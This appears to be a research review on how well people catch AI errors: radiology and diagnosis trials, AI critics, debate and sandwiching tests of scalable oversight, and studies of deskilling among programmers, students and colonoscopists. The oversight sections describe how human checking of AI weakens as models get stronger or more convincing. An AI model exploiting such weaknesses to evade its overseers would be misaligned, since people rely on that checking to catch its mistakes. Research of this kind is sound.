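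If training makes errors more convincing, catch rates from old experiments will overstate how often people catch new models' errors. Dratsch and colleagues presented false suggestions without supporting arguments, and Qazi and colleagues inserted their errors by hand. A current model's wrong answer may already have passed a good deal of automatic checking, and so be harder to spot than any error these researchers planted.

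### How many errors get past the checker

The number of errors that reach the public depends on how many the model makes and how many the checker catches. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms, inexperienced radiologists let through 80.2% of the AI's wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones let through 54.5%.

| AI error rate | Wrong suggestions | Errors that get past an inexperienced reader | Errors that get past a very experienced reader |
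|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 5 |

An inexperienced reader with the better AI lets through 8 errors, compared with 27 for an expert with the worse AI. In this example, the inexperienced reader lets through fewer errors than the expert if the better AI makes about a third fewer errors than the worse one, which means an error rate below 3.4%. Given how fast models have improved, an organisation might have an AI that good within months, whereas training a radiologist takes years.

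This comparison is somewhat unfair to the expert, who could use the better AI too. With the same AI, she lets through 13 fewer errors than the novice per 1,000 cases when the AI's error rate is 5%, and about 3 fewer when it is 1%, so her expertise prevents fewer errors as the AI improves. Preventing those three errors may well justify her salary if each would delay a cancer diagnosis, but not if each is a minor punctuation mistake.

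An organisation may also use the better AI to do more work. With an error rate of 1%, an inexperienced checker lets through 8 errors in 1,000 cases but 40 in 5,000, which is more than the expert let through with the old AI. Even if fewer errors get through, the total damage is higher once each error does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as before.

Errors that are harder to catch are less of a threat if the AI improves a lot. At an error rate of 1%, a novice who catches nothing lets through only 10 errors in 1,000. At 3%, the same novice would let through 30, and the organisation would have been slightly better off keeping its expert and the old AI. Catch rates could easily fall in this way, because someone who sees one wrong suggestion in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert than the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who saw one in nearly a third of cases.

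An average error rate can also hide the cases where a checker is most needed. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong 20% of the time on images from a new type of scanner. In 1,000 such images it would make 200 errors, of which the novice would miss 160 and the expert 109. Zewe reports that in the skin study people did much better than the AI when symptoms were unusual or the photograph showed something unexpected. The expert's advantage may therefore be largest where the AI's average error rate is least informative.

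The example so far counts only the AI's errors, but checkers also make mistakes. Even when the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category 17.7% of the time. Taken literally, an expert checking an AI with a 5% error rate would correct 23 wrong suggestions but replace 168 right ones with wrong answers. Her checking would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time. For an inexperienced reader, the threshold is about half the time. These numbers exaggerate the problem, because radiologists often disagree by one category on this scale and a checker can be told to overrule the AI only for a strong reason. But an organisation that measures how many errors its checkers catch should also measure how many they introduce.

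People working with AI have done better than this in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each image without it. The AI cut the reading workload by 44%, and screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. So a good AI can more than make up for less of experts' time. The trial did not test whether it can make up for radiologists having less expertise, which a hospital would need to know before it stopped training experts.

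## Whether tools can make up for missing expertise

If better software let a junior catch the errors a senior would, an organisation could manage with far fewer seniors. Researchers have tried aids ranging from a coloured light beside an AI's answer to a debate between two AIs. They have tested the simplest aids mostly on qualified doctors.

### A traffic light beside the answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning signal on 72 doctors who already had AI training. Each doctor worked on six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic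 light. The case score was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. In the same researchers' earlier trial in Pakistan, doctors given flawed advice scored about 12 points lower than doctors given sound advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by as much this time, the warnings recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss. But the score covers all six cases, so part of the gain may have come from doctors accepting more good recommendations when the light was green.

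The benchmark figure gives people accurate expectations of a system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a possible remedy for automation bias. Doctors can use the traffic light, but not the benchmark figure, to identify which case is wrong. The trial does not show how much each warning contributed.

The traffic light is an automatic checker that shows its result to a person, so it has the same weakness as all such checkers, which is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. It probably worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had written the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT gets a diagnosis wrong on its own, other models are more likely to agree with it, and the doctor may see a green light beside a wrong answer.

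### Reasons a doctor can check

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026). One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table's last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

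| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The reasoning helped doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors, as Spitzer and colleagues conclude, but only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis rejected wrong ones just as often as those who read the reasoning. The reasoning group did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists.

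Still, the reasoning did not harm these radiologists, whereas written explanations made lay people in the skin study follow wrong answers more often. Xu's account of that study fits here too, since a radiologist can test an explanation against the scan, while a lay reader can check little more than whether it is consistent, and wrong explanations are usually consistent too.

The format also matters. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. Experience made little difference to these results, but the radiologists averaged nearly 14 years of it, so the study can't show how the reasoning would affect beginners.

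### Comparing two diagnoses

Another way to help checkers is to make them produce their own answer and then show them where it differs from the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and 70 American doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The system put the doctor's diagnoses and its own in one table, marked the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% if the AI went first. An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant gain, so the comparison table probably helped.

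Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's view, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, so the AI introduced roughly one mistake for every four improvements.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. An AI that repeats the doctor's answer can't expose a mistake in it. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI record its diagnosis before it sees the doctor's.

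### Scoring non-experts against experts

The doctors in these trials could have done the task without AI. Research on scalable oversight deals with a harder situation, where the AI knows more than the person judging it. Researchers call the standard test "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the roles, and the test runs as follows:

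1. Researchers choose a task that the AI is able to do, that a non-expert can't do or judge alone, and that an expert can judge reliably.
2. The non-expert supervises the AI, using the method under test.
3. Experts judge the result, or supply the right answers in advance.
4. Researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves.

The experts only mark the test. If non-experts using the method come close to the expert standard, an organisation has some reason to use it on work for which it has no expert.

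Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022. People who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people alone or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the improvement. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

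Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on which such knowledge would rarely help. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two answers, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and could then change their minds. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but the model's own accuracy was 75%.

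In the reported results, the model got 25 of every 100 questions wrong, and participants ended with the right answer to about 9 of those. But they ended with the wrong answer to about 13 of the 75 that the model had right. In over a quarter of the conversations where someone overcame a wrong answer, the model had switched to the right one by itself. In just over half, people noticed the model contradicting itself, put together the right answer from what it told them, or did both, but a more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to notice.

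Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. An organisation could easily try this with any question that has two plausible answers.

In a second experiment, people had more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions online for about 20 minutes each, after reading GPT-4's answer and argument. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%, without the about 16 hours of research per person.

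When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that at least one of the research questions it listed would probably point a non-expert in the right direction. However, often fewer than half of the questions would, and a non-expert had no easy way to tell which. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after twenty minutes of research, even when the answers were wrong.

### AI critics

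An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. This could help a novice a great deal, because they may recognise a fault once the critic points to it, even if they would never have noticed it themselves. In an early test at OpenAI in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques helped people see flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so better critics may only offset the growing difficulty of finding errors.

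Recent AI critics can find many errors without human help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The error that only the scientist who knew the microphone array could identify was also an omission. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up if an organisation pooled the output of several critics.

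*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by running AI reviewers on clean copies of papers, and found a rate below 10% for most systems. Half of the false alarms were about mathematics, where many checkers would struggle to tell whether the AI reviewer was right. Changing the prompt alone raised one system's detection rate by more than 30 percentage points, so an AI reviewer's performance depends a lot on who sets it up.

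Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a critic finds 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound passages. In 1,000 passages with ten errors, it would raise about 57 flags, 7 of them correct. An expert might deal with them in an hour. A novice who accepted every flag would make about 50 unnecessary changes, and one who grew tired of false alarms would dismiss some real errors.

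*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags from AI evaluators at MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, were correct. The company then ran each evaluator several times and counted a failure only when every run agreed. It also chose a suitable model for each evaluator and relaxed the criteria. After these changes, 49% of the flags were correct, and the evaluators still caught every case in a set of obvious failures. That set contained no subtle failures, and the evaluators may now miss more of those.

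AI critics are most useful when the person receiving their flags can easily check them. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics chose which labels in large datasets people should check again. On a set of about 50,000 pictures of everyday things, the best critic sent people 2,692 labels that were already correct, compared with 4,866 for a random selection of the same size. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat, so the critic saved work without requiring expertise. Judging software design is less clear-cut. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), 17% of the usability problems Gemini reported and 18% of those ChatGPT reported were false alarms, compared with 0 to 14% for human inspectors.

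### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The AIs reply to each other for a few rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than to expose. A debater with a false answer has to defend every step of its argument, because its opponent needs to find only one that fails.

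*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In a 2022 experiment, short debates about a long text did not make judges more accurate. In a 2023 study with human debaters, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. But in a 2024 study with AI judges and no hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

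Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions that require specialist knowledge, recruiting 507 people for five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half the participants started with a mistaken view. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

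After the debate, the judges were still wrong about four times in ten on questions with only two possible answers. A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, was right 65.3% of the time. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total. An organisation that relied on these and sent the rest to an expert would still need the expert for most of its work.

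Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after debates, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before it saw any debate, so accepting its answers would have worked much better than asking non-experts to judge. Debate can still be useful for its intended purpose, which is supervising an AI whose direct answers people have reason to distrust. But an organisation that wants to catch occasional honest mistakes by a mostly reliable AI is closer to the situation in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, where help from the AI did not let people do better than accepting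 its answers. Debate may also become less effective as AI advances. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

### Work with no answer key

In all the experiments on chatting and debate, someone knew the right answer beforehand, and participants usually chose between two options. A consultant's client does not get a sound report and a flawed one to choose between.

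Reviews of new research are closer to professional work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer found that a paper had given numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another was the only reviewer to ask how a device could have both no protective layer and a polymer coating. A novice could confirm either problem with a little reading. But a novice might also have accepted one of Gemini 3.0's criticisms, which an expert answered by saying that the goal might be to get close to a certain accuracy, not to exceed it.

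Some work is too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes combining the partial judgements of several specialists. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. If the AI's answer is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist ruled it out. So if specialists rule out the AI's answer in 5% of cases, the AI is wrong in about 15%. This method estimates how often an AI is wrong without the correct answers, but it leaves most of the individual errors unidentified and still needs specialists.

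These methods have hardly been used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Assisted novices and unassisted experts

Recchia and colleagues had experts verify the answers to their questions but did not score unassisted experts on the same test, and Carro and colleagues recruited only non-experts. Their results therefore show how much non-experts improved with help, but not how close they came to an expert's level.

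Everett and colleagues' trial of joint diagnosis comes closer to comparing trainees who have AI with senior doctors who don't. It included 39 doctors still in specialist training and 31 senior ones. Years of experience made no significant difference to the scores, and doctors did better with the AI, so the trainees with AI probably outscored the senior doctors without it. But the trainees were already qualified doctors. The AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for doctors working without AI, so a complete novice could have outscored those doctors by copying the AI's answers, without catching any of its errors.

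A test of whether novices can replace expert checkers therefore has to score both groups on the cases the AI gets wrong and count how often they reject the AI's right answers, because average accuracy mostly reflects the AI's own performance. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People who were better than the AI at the task tended to gain from working with it, while people who were worse than the AI tended to make its results worse.

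## Whether people learn and keep skills while working with AI

Novices might learn to catch AI errors they miss today, and experts might lose that ability. The relevant measure for both is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. It can fall even as the person's work with AI improves, because the AI compensates for the lost skill. Researchers have studied skill formation mostly in short experiments with novices, and most of the evidence on deskilling comes from studies of doctors.

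### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn a library, a collection of ready-made code, while using it for work under time pressure. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

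The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on debugging (working out why code fails) and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and learned from them. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who leaves out the instruction to wait for an operation gets a warning, and has to learn how Trio handles waiting in order to fix the code. Shen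 and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is less reliable than the overall scores. If it holds up, using AI does the most harm to beginners' debugging, the skill they would most need for checking AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly everyone in the AI group by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
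|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

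The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Stronger programmers may be more inclined to ask for explanations. Asking only about concepts took no longer than working without AI, which averaged 23 minutes, so a junior who works that way doesn't seem to lose time. Copying out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and made no noticeable difference to the quiz scores.

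The participants had little reason to learn Trio, because Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. An employee who expected to need the library the next week might have been more attentive. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents, but they plausibly expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave less for the person to do.

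### Logic puzzles with help for sale

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured people's skill before and after they had help. They gave 124 people puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone, then practiced for 20 minutes, then worked alone again. During practice, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal the position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

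Between the first phase and the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the no-AI and cheap-help groups about one time in ten. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

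People improved more if they had spent a larger share of each puzzle working alone before asking for help. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for this and for initial ability, the number of requests made no difference. Someone who struggles for two minutes and then asks for three hints may learn more than someone who asks for one hint immediately. However, more capable people may also wait longer before asking.

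Wu and colleagues then tried to predict people's final unaided scores from their practice scores. The predictions were about 6% too high on average for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for people who had not. The error was small in this experiment, but a supervisor who knew only the quality of trainees' assisted work would overrate those who had relied on AI.

### AI instead of practice, and AI in practice

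In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Song Yao, a professor of marketing at Washington University in St. Louis, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating. The study distinguishes two ways of using AI. In the "substitute" mode, the AI solves the problem and the learner gets no practice. In the "complement" mode, the learner still does the work, and the AI explains, gives hints or checks.

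Yao writes the skill that a person acquires as

z = L(e, a),

where e is the effort they put into practice and a is how much they use AI. More AI use makes each hour of effort teach more, but L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort learns nothing however much AI they use. Suppose a student has ten hours for practice, and AI makes each hour of real effort worth an hour and a half. If she puts in all ten hours, she learns as much as she would in 15 hours without AI. If she hands eight of them to the AI, the remaining two are worth only three. With these numbers, AI improves her learning only if she hands over less than a third of her practice.

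Yao could not see who was using AI, so he looked for signs of it in practice records. A person who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into one score and compared it with how much people's ratings rose after ChatGPT's release. He did this separately for people who had and had not reached the finals of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both contests ban AI and supervise their finalists in person.

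Among people who had not reached either contest, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. The link was nearly twice as strong among those who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in 2021, and close to zero among those who joined before 2019. Yao found no clear link among the elite contestants. At the collegiate contest, contestants who had started since Copilot's release did better if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern, but this result is based on 67 people and narrowly missed statistical significance.

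Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice, so the AI-like pattern among those who remain mostly comes from people using it to learn. However, the pattern may partly reflect something other than AI use. Practice had begun to change before ChatGPT appeared, and newer and older users differed most on fairly hard problems, where an AI was less likely to get the first attempt right. Yao calls the contrast between elite contestants and everyone else suggestive, and it depends on which users he counts as active. Under his loosest definition, the elite contestants' gains also fell as the score rose.

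Even if Yao's interpretation is right, the contests might only reveal who had been practising, or people might practise properly because they know a test without AI is coming. An organisation that introduced such a test would get better-trained juniors if expecting it made them practise. Otherwise, it would mainly find out how many of its juniors had learned the job.

### When people learn from the AI

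Customer-support staff seem to learn from an AI that works beside them. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped staff who answered customers by chat resolve 15% more problems on average, as Shen and Tamkin report, and it helped novices most. During outages, according to Yao, people who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If the AI had only been doing their work for them, they should have returned to their old speed.

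These staff kept their gains and the programmers learning Trio did not, likely because a support worker meets the same few problems repeatedly and can reuse each good answer she sends. A programmer who pastes in a solution to a problem she sees once has much less chance to absorb it. But the speed of a chat doesn't show whether the worker could tell that a suggested answer was wrong. She might have memorised a standard reply about refunds without knowing the refund rules.

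In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao also describes, patent lawyers drafted better with AI. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. The junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If half of a firm's juniors improved by ten points and half got worse by ten, a firm that looked only at the average would see no change, even though fewer of the second half would become able to check AI's work.

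### Tutors that withhold the answer

Whether people learn from an AI depends partly on what it will do for them. The clearest comparison is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, and others with a version set up to give hints instead of solutions. All of them then took an exam without AI. The table compares both groups with students who had no AI at any point.

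| What students practised with | Practice scores | Exam scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The hints prevented the loss the unrestricted chatbot caused, but there is no sign that they taught students more than practising alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were a great success. The tutor used the same model as the chatbot, with different instructions, so an employer could set up something similar without training a new AI.

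Other trials of unrestricted chatbots have had conflicting results. Barcaui found that, among 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the usual way. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI help made people do worse on later tasks without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But Contractor and Reyes, who supervised 211 people in person, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group from 50th place in 100 to about 39th. Most of the gain remained a week later.

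According to Fan, the gains in Contractor and Reyes' study went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. This agrees with what Shen and Tamkin saw among the programmers. But in all these experiments, people chose what to ask. Only a trial that randomly assigns the type of help, as Bastani and colleagues' did, can show that the help made the difference, and even then some students will use a hint without thinking about it.

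An AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and only comment on the result. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most of the qualities measured. Chess players have trained against computers for decades, and they also still have to think about every move themselves. According to Yao, this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

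However, withholding help does not always teach people more. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback for a semester. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who got specific directions as for those who got only questions to reflect on. Students who got both revised the most. A novice may not know how to answer a question such as "What might be missing here?"

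The results on tutors give some support to the view that training will adapt, but they come mostly from tasks where the tutor could have the right answer. On a merger agreement or an unusual tax case, the tutor may not have it, and its hints could then pass its mistakes on to a junior.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and patients of doctors who find more of them are less likely to develop it later. An AI system can mark anything suspicious in the video.

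In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. The doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had the AI on some days but not on others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it. At those rates, a doctor doing 100 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about six fewer patients than before.

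The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. Patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the clinics may have sent patients who were more likely to have disease to the rooms with AI. The study also covered only 19 doctors. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a hypothesis for others to test.

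Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or larger.

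| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After the researchers took it away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their starting odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, so the Norwegian trial is some evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

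Most of the less experienced doctors' rise to 36.3% in the table came from a change in who did the colonoscopies, rather than from anything the doctors learned from the AI. Three of the seven, who had found fewer growths than the others from the start, did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies before AI but only 56 of 476 after it. The other four found growths in 37.5% of colonoscopies before AI and 38.8% after it. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

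The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may therefore be temporary. A doctor used to the AI pointing things out might look less carefully on a day without it, but regain the habit of looking carefully after a few weeks without it. Scientific American quotes the Polish researchers' own explanation that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI, which also sounds more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge.

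That would make the problem easier to fix, but a hospital that keeps using AI would still have it. A doctor checking the AI is useful mainly for finding growths it misses, and neither study measured how well doctors did that while using AI. A doctor used to looking where the AI points might do it badly, even if her skills would recover completely after a month without AI.

Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring but no more conclusive. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in what they detected without AI. Only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. But the experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss caused by AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees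 who learned with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained ones did. The study compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Accountants who forgot how

A skill that people don't use for many years may be harder to recover. In a 2018 study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at a group of accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job, Scientific American reports.

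These accountants no longer knew the steps, which is more serious than a lapse of attention. The finding comes from one group with no comparison group, so some of them might have forgotten those tasks anyway. But it matches what Bainbridge expected of plant operators who stop running the plant by hand. It also suggests that the colonoscopy studies, which covered months, may have been too short to reveal the worst losses. Still, people usually relearn a job faster than beginners learn it, so a firm whose accountants have lost their skills is better off than one whose accountants never learned.

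### When the expert no longer needs a junior

A junior can also miss out on learning when only the expert uses the machine. In a conventional operation, a surgeon often needs help, and a trainee learns by giving it. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console. Matt Beane's 2019 study found that surgical trainees took less part in operations once hospitals brought in robots, because the expert could manage without their help. According to Yao's summary, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn.

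A tutor that gave hints would not have helped these trainees with the operation itself, because nobody was giving them that work. AI agents could take work away from junior office staff in the same way. Suppose a law partner used to ask an associate for a first draft, mark it up and discuss the changes. If the partner can now get the draft from an agent and correct it in twenty minutes, the associate loses both the drafting and the discussion. The associate may still have a job, and may use AI well in the work that remains.

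Some trainees found other ways to learn, which supports the view that people adapt, but others did not. A hospital needs every surgeon it qualifies to be competent, not only those resourceful enough to teach themselves. Practice is also easier to track in surgery than in most office work. A hospital can count the operations a trainee has performed, but a law firm rarely knows how many contracts an associate has drafted without help.

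### Why usage records can't settle it

The experiments on learning are short compared with a career. Learning Trio and solving the puzzles each took about an hour, while five years of full-time work is roughly 9,000 hours. Even the patent lawyers' three months are a small part of the time it takes to become a senior lawyer. No experiment could yet have followed novices with and without AI until they became senior, because someone who started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has been working for less than four years.

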